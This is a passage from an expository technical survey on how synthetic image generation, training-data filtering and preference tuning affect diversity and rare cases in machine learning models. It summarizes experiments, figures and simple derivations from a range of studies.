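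The narrowing that Adamkiewicz and colleagues blame is visible in the newer models' pictures, which often center the subject against a plain or blurred background. Classifiers tended to be more accurate on real photographs when their generated training sets had higher coverage and lower density. But the models that generated these sets also differ in architecture, training data and tuning, so this correlation cannot establish the cause.

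The main rival explanation is that generated images have unrealistic texture. To test it, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained some classifiers on depth maps, which keep shapes but discard color and texture, and others to use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to show whole shapes. Training on generated rather than real images hurt the depth-map classifiers much less than the patch classifiers. Likewise, classifiers that saw only coarse structure did better than those that saw only fine detail. Unrealistic texture therefore causes some of the loss in performance.

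Compression may be one source of bad texture. Many of these generators work on a compressed form of the picture and expand it at the end. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through this process and trained a classifier on the results. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.5% with the compressor from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and to 70.6% with the one from FLUX. When the classifier saw only fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.6% and 37.7%, respectively. Compression harms fine detail about equally in the older and newer models, so it cannot explain the decline between them.

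The best evidence that variety matters comes from changing the prompts. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, then added these descriptions to the class names in the prompts. Classifiers trained on the resulting images improved markedly, most of all with the newer generators. The descriptions also raised coverage and lowered density, contrary to the summary in the paper's introduction. But classifiers that relied on texture hardly improved, so the descriptions must have fixed something other than texture.

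They may have fixed some labels. The ImageNet class "crane" in this test contains lifting machines, but the word alone could easily produce pictures of birds. However, classifiers trained on real photographs recognized most of the pictures made from class names, so wrong labels cannot be the main problem.

Another check reduced the number of descriptions to 100 per class and generated five images from each. This hurt the results of the newer models that had gained most from detailed prompts more than those of the models that already did well with class names. For these newer models, new random noise was a poor substitute for a new description. Lack of variety is therefore a cause of their failure with short prompts, and texture probably accounts for part of the gap that remains with long prompts.

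### When the prompt has to supply the variety

*The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency* (Zhang, Courville and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason short prompts work badly. Developers now often train image generators on long, machine-written captions, so a bare class name is more general than most of the captions the model was trained on.

They demonstrated the problem with artificial data in four clusters, representing white cats, black cats, white dogs and black dogs. They trained a model only on full descriptions such as "white cat", then gave it the prompt "cat". To produce both kinds of cat in the right proportions, the sampler must combine the slopes for "white cat" and "black cat", weighting each by how probable the noisy picture is under that description. A diffusion model learns the slopes but not these probabilities.

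Without guidance, the samples had a Vendi score (a measure of diversity) of 1.43, compared with 1.82 for the real mixture. With guidance at s = 2, the score fell to 1.03, and the samples gathered between the two clusters, where there was almost no training data. The reverse task of combining conditions was easier. A model trained on single words such as "black" and "dog" could produce black dogs, because it only had to add the two words' effects on the slope.

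In real image generators, longer prompts made the pictures from any one prompt more alike. This effect leveled off at around 30 words for most models, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models stop following all the details at that point. But the pictures from all the prompts together generally covered more of the real photographs when prompts were longer, because different descriptions produce different narrow sets.

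Captions of real photographs can also preserve the share of a rare case. If 1% of the photographs in a class show fog, about five of 500 captions should mention it, whatever weather the generator usually draws. This works only if the captioning model detects the fog and the generator can draw it. It also requires the real photographs, which is why Adamkiewicz and colleagues call their own captions a best case.

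A developer without real photographs can ask a language model to expand one short prompt into many detailed ones. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with expansions of up to 30 words, variety rose, sometimes above that of real photographs, and coverage usually improved. But precision and density fell because the language model added details that the real photographs did not contain. Zhang and colleagues did not train classifiers on the generated images, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. The language model also tends to add what is usual for it, so a rare situation may stay missing unless someone asks for it.

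Prompts can add cases that are scarce in the real training set. Fan and colleagues tested their classifiers on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings, and on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as cartoons and sculptures. Classifiers trained on images generated from 80 prompt templates, some of which ask for a sketch, a cartoon or a tattoo, did better on both tests than classifiers trained on images generated from captions of real photographs, but worse on ordinary photographs. With enough generated images, some classifiers also did better on these two tests than classifiers trained on the real ImageNet photographs.

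### Steering toward a few real examples

Dall'Asen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Utility of Synthetic Images through Chamfer Guidance*, use real photographs directly during sampling. Their method steers a whole batch of pictures toward a small set of real examples of the same class. It turns all the pictures into numerical features and reduces the Chamfer distance between the two sets:

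distance = average over real examples of (squared distance to the nearest generated picture) + average over generated pictures of (squared distance to the nearest real example)

Reducing the average over real examples spreads the batch across all of them, because that average grows when any example has no similar generated picture. The average over generated pictures grows when a picture resembles none of the examples, so reducing it keeps the batch realistic. Every five sampling steps, the method estimates the finished pictures and adjusts them to shorten the distance.

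For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the coverage score was 0.39 without guidance, 0.60 with ordinary guidance at s = 6.5, and 0.91 with 32 real examples per class. Ordinary guidance raised coverage even though it reduced recall from 0.66 to 0.42. A likely reason is that many unguided pictures are too malformed to resemble any real photograph.

This makes it risky to choose the guidance strength by coverage score. Of the ordinary settings that Dall'Asen and colleagues compared for Stable Diffusion 1.5, s = 6.5 gave the best combination of precision and coverage. In the sweep by Fan and colleagues, the same strength lowered accuracy by 15 points or more.

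Dall'Asen and colleagues generated 1.3 million pictures from class names and trained a classifier on them to see whether the pictures were useful. They tested it on ordinary photographs, drawings, and ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong.

| Training pictures | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, s = 1 | 47.7% | 20.5% | 1.5% |
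| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Chamfer Guidance | 54.9% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, s = 1 | 37.8% | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Chamfer Guidance | 53.7% | 34.4% | 5.3% |
| 1.3 million real photographs | 82.6% | 32.5% | 29.4% |

In this table, Chamfer Guidance uses 32 real examples per class. It gained 7 points on ordinary photographs with the older generator and 16 with the newer one, almost closing the gap between them. Because the newer model itself did not change, this supports the view that much of its disadvantage comes from which pictures it tends to produce. On drawings, classifiers trained on the newer model's pictures did slightly better than those trained on 1.3 million real photographs.

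The results on ImageNet-A are much weaker. Accuracy rose several-fold but stayed near 5%, compared with 29.4% with training on real photographs. ImageNet-A's difficult pictures are closer than drawings to the unusual cases that matter for safety, but the dataset contains many kinds of difficulty and does not measure any particular rare case.

Randomly chosen examples are unlikely to include a rare case. If 1% of the photographs in a class show the case, a random choice of 32 has a 28% chance of including it, and a choice of two has a 2% chance. A developer who knows about the case can deliberately include an example. One example among 32 makes up about 3% of the average over real examples, three times the case's natural share. Dall'Asen and colleagues did not test this approach.

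Chamfer Guidance was tested on regions that generators represent poorly. On GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from around the world, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored worst for Africa. Chamfer Guidance with four examples raised coverage of the African photographs from 0.32 to 0.43. The test did not include a classifier.

Adding generated pictures to a small real dataset also improved accuracy. A classifier trained on 32,000 real photographs, 32 per class, reached 34.1% on ImageNet. Adding 1.3 million pictures made by Stable Diffusion 1.5 at s = 1 raised this to 59.1%, and adding the same number made with Chamfer Guidance raised it to 63.8%. On ImageNet-A, however, the classifier trained on real photographs and Chamfer Guidance pictures scored 2.7%, less than the 5.1% from generated pictures alone.

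### Generating more of a rare class

Steering can help most directly when it targets the rare case itself. In *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026) tried this with cracks in magnetic tiles and a rare condition in chest X-rays. They used about 50 real pictures of each to train a small add-on for the image generator FLUX.2. They then generated about 1,000 more pictures of each at s = 0.5 to 1.5 and added different numbers of them to a classifier's training set. All the test pictures were real.

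In the tile test, recall is the share of real cracks that the classifier caught. It is unrelated to the recall score for variety. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

| Generated cracks per real crack | Share of cracks caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 0.051 |
| 1 | 45.0% | 0.242 |
| 4 | 42.3% | 0.296 |
| 10 | 49.5% | 0.251 |
| 20 | 65.8% | 0.235 |

With 20 generated cracks per real one, the classifier caught ten times as many cracks as it did with no generated cracks. But F1 peaked at four per real crack, because false alarms increased beyond that ratio. The averages imply that roughly one alarm in four or five was correct at four per real crack, and only about one in seven at 20. Which ratio is better depends on how much worse a missed crack is than a needless inspection.

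Dushenev and colleagues suggest that too many generated pictures distort the training set. Their tile results do not fit this explanation well, because training only on generated cracks gave an F1 of 0.310, higher than with any mixture of real and generated ones. The paper reports averages over five data splits but not their spread, so some of these differences may be chance.

For the X-rays, adding four generated images per real one raised the share of sick patients the classifier caught from 13% to 74%, and its F1 score from 0.19 to 0.69. Adding 20 per real one raised them only to 54% and 0.54. But the classifier got worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones. Its ranking score, measured across all alarm thresholds, fell from 0.85 without generated images to 0.68 with four per real one. The original classifier already ranked patients well but raised too few alarms, so lowering its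 threshold might have caught many of the missed patients without any generated images. For the tiles, the ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.31, so the classifier did learn something new from the generated cracks.

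## What filtering removes from training data

Dushenev and colleagues added rare examples to a training set. Filtering can remove such examples. Developers filter both web data and model outputs, and two common filters are a threshold and best-of-n selection.

### How each filter treats a rare case

A threshold drops every example that scores below a fixed value. Suppose 1% of a million examples show a rare case, and the threshold keeps 95% of the common examples but only 40% of the rare ones, perhaps because the scoring model was trained on few examples like them.

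| | Before | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 990,000 | 940,500 | 49,500 |
| Rare case | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of the rare case | 1% | 0.42% | 10.8% |

The filter removes more than half of the rare examples, even though it shrinks the dataset by less than 6%. The 4,000 rare examples that remain are the highest-scoring ones, which are probably the least unusual.

Raising the threshold by one standard deviation cuts the rare case's share from 0.42% to 0.14%, if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The stricter filter keeps 74% of the common cases and 10.5% of the rare one. Adding a different filter with the same pass rates as the original and independent errors cuts the share from 0.42% to 0.18%, whereas running the original filter again changes nothing, because every remaining example has already passed it. Many pipelines for web data use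 several filters in a row.

Best-of-n selection generates n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Let u be the fraction of the model's possible outputs that score lower than a given output, so that u = 0.5 for the median. The winner ranks below u only if all n outputs do, which has probability u^n. The derivative of u^n gives the density of winners at each rank:

density at u = n × u^(n−1)

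Without selection, the density is 1 at every rank. With n = 16, the density at the median is 16 × 0.5^15 = 1/2,048, so an output of median score becomes 2,048 times rarer. The very best outputs become 16 times more common, and outputs below about the 83rd percentile become rarer.

A 1% case's share of the winners therefore depends on where its scores rank. If its scores are the top 1%, it makes up 15% of the winners. If they are spread evenly over all ranks, it keeps its 1% share. If they are spread evenly over the lower half, its share falls to about one in 3.3 million.

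Best-of-n selection works separately on each prompt, so it narrows the answers without changing the mix of prompts. After best-of-16 selection, 100 prompts about gas leaks still give 100 answers about gas leaks, but few of those answers are unusual. A single threshold applied to all outputs, however, can remove every answer to a difficult prompt.

### Losses that developers did not intend

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) is an early account of a filter that changed more than its developers intended. OpenAI trained classifiers to find violent and sexual pictures in the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all of these pictures and accepted many false alarms, because it is much easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not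 break OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI tested the filters by training an earlier image generator, GLIDE, with and without them. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. The filters had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in captions and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested that the dataset might show women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased. But the ratio of "woman" to "man" in captions fell by only about 9%. Either the ratio of women to men fell further in pictures of executives, or the model amplified a small difference.

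OpenAI made its filters less selective for a later model, DALL·E 3. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

Filters for quality can also change who appears in a dataset. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (*Who's in and who's out?*, 2024) audited a filter based on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. They applied it to 12.8 million captioned pictures from DataComp, a benchmark for building such datasets, and kept the top 30%. English captions passed 48% of the time, so their share rose from 36% to about 57%. Captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms. Among pictures with a single detected face, men outnumbered women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards.

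Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, because groups that are already scarce lose a larger fraction of their examples. The pattern did not hold for every group. Pictures that a similarity method grouped as Black passed the filter more often than those it grouped as White, although the White group was by far the largest. Software guessed the gender and race of the people shown, so its errors may account for some of the differences.

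A more recent audit found that text filters affect groups differently. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four published filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and compared groups within the sentences that at least one filter flagged. Of these, a list of sexual words flagged 77% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 49% of those that mention cisgender people. A list of slurs showed a smaller difference in the other direction, at 3.5% and 5.7%. Because the sample leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, these figures show which filters affect which groups, but not how much text about each group the filters remove overall.

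Two annotators also reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones that the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues had chosen extra sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters may make fewer such mistakes on ordinary text. All four filters also missed 2,948 toxic or demeaning sentences that one safety model found.

Even text that looks worthless can be useful to a large model. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. Small models did better with filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) predicted new text best when trained on the unfiltered sample, provided they trained long enough. Adding documents with their words in random order to that sample improved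 results further in most of the versions tested.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full archive of 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would start to outperform a standard filtered version once training uses about 10^30 arithmetic operations. Below that, filtering still improves average performance. These results measure average prediction error, not performance on rare cases.

### What a model can produce without examples

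A threshold on a model's outputs removes the outputs that fail it. Filtering the training data doesn't necessarily prevent such outputs, because a trained model can combine what it has learned to produce examples that were not in the training data.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured this with an image generator. They trained the same model on about 8 million pictures, changing only the share of unsafe ones, such as violent or sexual images. Each trained model then produced 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content.

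| Unsafe pictures in the training data | Unsafe pictures among the outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the original data) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing every picture that the safety classifier flagged lowered the share of unsafe outputs by only 4 percentage points. Removing every picture flagged by any of four classifiers eliminated 14.7% of the data, but 13.6% of the outputs were still unsafe. Unsafe pictures that the classifiers missed could not explain that many unsafe outputs. Friedrich and colleagues attribute them mainly to the generator's ability to combine familiar elements.

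For ordinary prompts, about 1% of the outputs were unsafe whatever the training data contained. Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality or how well pictures matched their prompts, although the loss of a rare harmless case may not show up in such average scores.

The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. Training on the same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe outputs when they were mixed into 8 million pictures and 26.2% when they were mixed into 1 million. A filter can therefore increase the influence of the harmful data it misses if it also removes a lot of harmless data.

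### Removing dangerous knowledge

Language models offer better evidence that filtering can remove an ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, by keeping them from learning knowledge related to biological weapons. They tested for this knowledge with questions on harmless but related biology.

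The strong filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. For another model, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and removed only 5.0% of all documents in that phase, so it kept nearly half of those the keywords had flagged.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. On the test that scored each possible answer without showing the model the other choices, the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics were close to chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times as many as models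 with safeguards added after training.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a passage containing it appeared in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this. No defense withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

Two studies from 2026 improve on filtering whole documents. Both use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and try to preserve the closely related subject of biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens and left the rest of each document in place. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with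 about 1/30 of the computing power.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models normally on filtered text, but after every 50 steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted them as well as a model trained on unfiltered text did. At about 1 billion parameters, this took 2.09 million tokens with the added steps and 0.10 million with filtering alone. General text prediction barely changed, but performance on biology questions fell somewhat more than with filtering alone.

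Even 2.09 million tokens is very little text, and the filtered model in this test recovered after far less fine-tuning than the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. However, Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, including their style and common vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specific facts. Facts are probably harder to relearn, so neither result gives a general figure for how much fine-tuning it takes to undo filtering.

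Some developers of biology models already rely on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the genome model Evo 2 leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and plants.

### Keeping some toxic text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of training data made a model less likely to write such text but also worse at identifying it.

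Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic training text could help developers suppress toxicity later. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. The table gives average toxicity on one test, scored from 0 to 100.

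| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% of data from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak activation steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong activation steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |

DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The activation steering here pushes the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. Li and colleagues found that this direction was easier to identify after the model was trained on 4chan posts, probably because it had learned to separate toxicity from other features.

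Weak steering gives the fairest comparison because it harmed general text prediction slightly, and almost equally, in both models. Strong steering harmed the model trained on 4chan posts more than the other model. Under steering, the benefit peaked at 10% 4chan data, and toxicity rose again with more. Fine-tuning on example answers benefited little from the toxic data.

Without any treatment, the model trained on 4chan posts was the more toxic of the two. Anyone who downloads it and turns off the steering gets that toxicity back, so this approach is better suited to developers who control how people use the model than to those who release the weights.

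### Why both results can hold

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering is effective against precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, because only a few documents contain it. They expect it to be less effective against tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model needs no special facts to be rude, and it can learn the words from almost any part of its training data.

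Rathi and Radford tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject missing from its training data. They taught their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

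Rathi and Radford propose that a filtered model can recognize medical text because it is unfamiliar. Toxic text is harder to recognize this way because it combines familiar words into something harmful. Their filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered one, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Such a model might refuse everything about viruses, but it would probably struggle to tell a question about vaccines from one about making a virus more dangerous.

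Filtering can help when a model should lack the knowledge altogether, but it can harm a model that has to recognize rare cases within a subject. A chemistry assistant, for example, has to tell a disguised request for a poison from real homework. If filtering has removed the relevant chemistry from its training data, the assistant cannot supply a recipe for the poison from memory, but it may also fail to recognize one in a document that a user asks it to summarize.

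Developers may be able to suppress a model's harmful output while keeping its ability to recognize harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting selected weights from trained models sharply reduced harmful answers, while the models could still largely detect and explain harm. But fine-tuning on harmful examples restored much of the harmful output. For a model whose weights anyone can download, filtering the knowledge out of the training data gives more lasting protection than deleting weights.

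Most of these experiments use models far smaller than the leading ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results, so tests on larger models may remain scarce.

### Repairing a filter

One way to remove less is to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, which keeps the rest of a document that mentions a disease in one sentence. In tests with 521-million-parameter models, Rathi and Radford found that token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did, for the same loss of medical ability.

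Another option is to filter each group separately. If a developer lowers the threshold for the rare case in the first example until 95% of it passes, 9,500 rare examples remain and their share returns to 1%. Likewise, keeping the top 30% of captions within each language would have left English at 36% of the DataComp sample. This method requires group labels before filtering. A lower threshold also admits more unwanted material from the group, which matters if the group contains more of it than other groups do.

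Reweighting after filtering makes the remaining examples count for more during training. OpenAI illustrates this with a dataset of equal numbers of cats and dogs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, twice as many cats as dogs remain, and counting every dog twice restores the balance.

OpenAI did this without naming groups by training a classifier to predict whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. A picture with an 80% predicted chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier that would detect only broad categories, because one that learned the filter's exact rule would give nearly every remaining picture the same weight and leave the balance unchanged. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values.

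Reweighting cannot bring back lost variety, and it cannot restore a rare case at all if the filter removed every instance of it. In the first example, a weight of about 2.4 restores the rare case to a 1% share, but the data still contains only 4,000 different instances of it, chosen for their high scores.

Developers can also label unwanted text instead of deleting it. Li and colleagues compared two versions of this method from earlier work. One adds a toxicity score to each training text, and the other adds a sentence labeling the text as toxic or non-toxic. Users then request non-toxic text by including the same kind of label in the prompt. On the test in the table above, the two versions scored 22.0 and 19.0, compared with 41.4 for clean data without labels. On a second test they scored 28.3 and 30.1, compared with 31.2, so the benefit depended heavily on the prompts. Both versions also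 made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

These repairs all work better if developers know what the filter removed. OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering, which took only a few minutes for hundreds of millions of pictures. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish word lists along with how often the lists flag text about different groups. Such counts can reveal a loss only if someone thinks to look for it.

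Reading a random sample of the discarded examples can also reveal unexpected losses. In the first example, the rare case makes up 10.8% of what the threshold drops, so a sample of 100 discarded examples would include about 11 instances of it. A sample of 100 from the unfiltered data would include about one, and 100 kept examples would probably include none. This does not work for best-of-16 selection, which discards 15 of every 16 outputs, so the discarded outputs look much like the original mix. A developer has to compare the selected outputs with unselected ones instead.

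## How preference tuning narrows a model's outputs

Best-of-n selection discards most of a model's answers after the model writes them, while preference tuning changes the model itself so that it seldom writes those answers.

Tuning a language model usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. People then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these choices, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a reward model. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace human preferences with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

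### The ideal result of reward training

Written out, the usual objective of reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model is

average of r(y) − β × average of log[q(y)/p(y)]

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, p(y) is its probability under the starting model, and q(y) is its probability under the tuned model. Both averages are over the tuned model's answers. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the tuned model from the starting one. The penalty coefficient β is the same as α in the earlier formula.

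To find the best q, define a target distribution

t(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log[t(y)/p(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels p(y) and leaves

β log Z − β × average of log[q(y)/t(y)]

The first term is constant. The average in the second term is the divergence of q from t, which is zero when q = t and positive otherwise. The ideal tuned model is therefore t, the starting model reweighted by exp(reward/β). DPO has the same ideal result.

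Suppose a model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and that answer's reward is 1 lower than every other answer's. This is a mild preference, since in the usual reward model a gap of 1 means people would choose the better answer 73% of the time. The rare answer's odds start at 1 to 99, and ideal tuning multiplies them by exp(−1/β). At β = 1, its share falls to 0.37%. At β = 0.1, it falls to about 0.00005%, or one in 2 million.

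A higher reward raises the rare answer's share just as strongly. If its reward is higher by 1, the share rises to 2.7% at β = 1 and to 99.6% at β = 0.1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the penalty prevents collapse, because the tuned model can still give every answer the starting model could. But an answer that remains possible is still too rare to learn from if it appears only once in 2 million answers.

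Tuning on human preferences can also penalize an answer for being rare. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that annotators tend to favor answers with a higher probability p(y) under the untuned model, even among equally correct ones. Suppose this preference adds 0.1 × log p(y) to the reward. At β = 0.1, the weight then includes an extra factor of p(y), which squares the ratio between two otherwise equal answers, so 99 to 1 becomes 9,801 to 1.

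### How a majority becomes nearly unanimous

When people disagree about which answer is better, the same formula exaggerates the majority's view. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work this out for two answers. If a fraction m of people prefer the first, the reward model learns a gap of log[m/(1 − m)]. Dividing by β and taking the exponential gives the ratio of the two answers in the tuned model:

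ratio = [m/(1 − m)]^(1/β)

This assumes that the starting model gives both answers equally often. The exponent is large in practice because developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1.

| People who prefer the first answer | Its share at β = 1 | Its share at β = 0.1 | Its share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

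Some of this amplification is useful. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues use, raters disagree about 37% of the time, and much of that may be random error. If so, amplifying the majority preference cancels out individual mistakes, as a vote would.

The amplification does harm when sometimes only the minority answer works. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates can solve it, a model that kept the 40% share would have a 99.97% chance of trying them at least once in 16 attempts. At β = 0.1, the ideal tuned model tries coordinates in only 1.7% of attempts, so the chance falls to 24%.

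### Whether the objective itself causes collapse

Researchers often blame a loss of variety on poor exploration during training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that even perfect training would cause it. (Mode collapse means that a model concentrates on one kind of output, or mode, when several would do.) Their argument starts from the ratio of any two answers in the ideal tuned model:

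t(a)/t(b) = p(a)/p(b) × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

When β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the starting model, is small, even a slight difference in reward between two answers greatly changes the ratio of their probabilities. If the rewards are equal, that ratio stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β.

Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method in 9% of its attempts and by a rare method in 1%, and gets the rest wrong. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0. At β = 0.1, the ideal tuned model uses the common method 90% of the time and the rare one 10%. The rare method becomes ten times more frequent because the wrong answers almost disappear, but the common method stays nine times as frequent as the rare one, whatever the value of β. If the rare method earns 0.99 instead of 1, a β of 0.001 makes the common method about 200,000 times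 as frequent as the rare one.

How far the ideal model collapses depends on the rewards and the starting model as well as the objective. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, penalizing the divergence in the other direction doesn't reliably prevent collapse either.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the cause in the average reward itself. An answer contributes to the average in proportion to how often the model gives it, so training pushes common answers harder. In their simplified model, the logarithm of the ratio between answers i and j changes at the rate

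p(i) × a(i) − p(j) × a(j)

where a is the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the average. In the example above, a is 0.9 for both correct methods at the start. The common method gets a push of 0.081 and the rare one a push of 0.009, so the gap between them widens although their rewards are equal.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model pulls the ratio back toward its original value, so this drift matters most in training without one. The theory does not predict how far the ratio drifts before developers stop training, so that has to be measured.

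### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They studied Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers released saved copies from every stage of training. From 13 of these copies, each with about 7 billion parameters, they collected 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summarizing, mathematics, programming, story writing and questions about values. For their main score, they converted each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaged the distance between pairs.

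The copies come from three training routes. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model (the model before any tuning) to reinforcement learning, without supervised tuning or DPO. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Route | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
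|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety in both full routes happens before preference tuning begins. For Think, supervised tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by only two other models. Those models are similar, so imitating them leaves little variety for DPO to remove.

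The Instruct route started from the Think model after its supervised stage and trained it further on answers from a wider range of sources. This raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level, but DPO then removed much of the gain. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data largely determines when the loss occurs. But they did not vary the number of teachers on its own, so any further training might have restored some diversity.

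Reinforcement learning had a small average effect on diversity, even though the Think and Instruct routes used it without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is evidence against reading Sinha and colleagues' result as a prediction of rapid collapse, though some tasks did fit that prediction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning in the Instruct route removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's.

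On story prompts, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, a tuned model, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different stories among 16, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A language model acting as judge still preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

#### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

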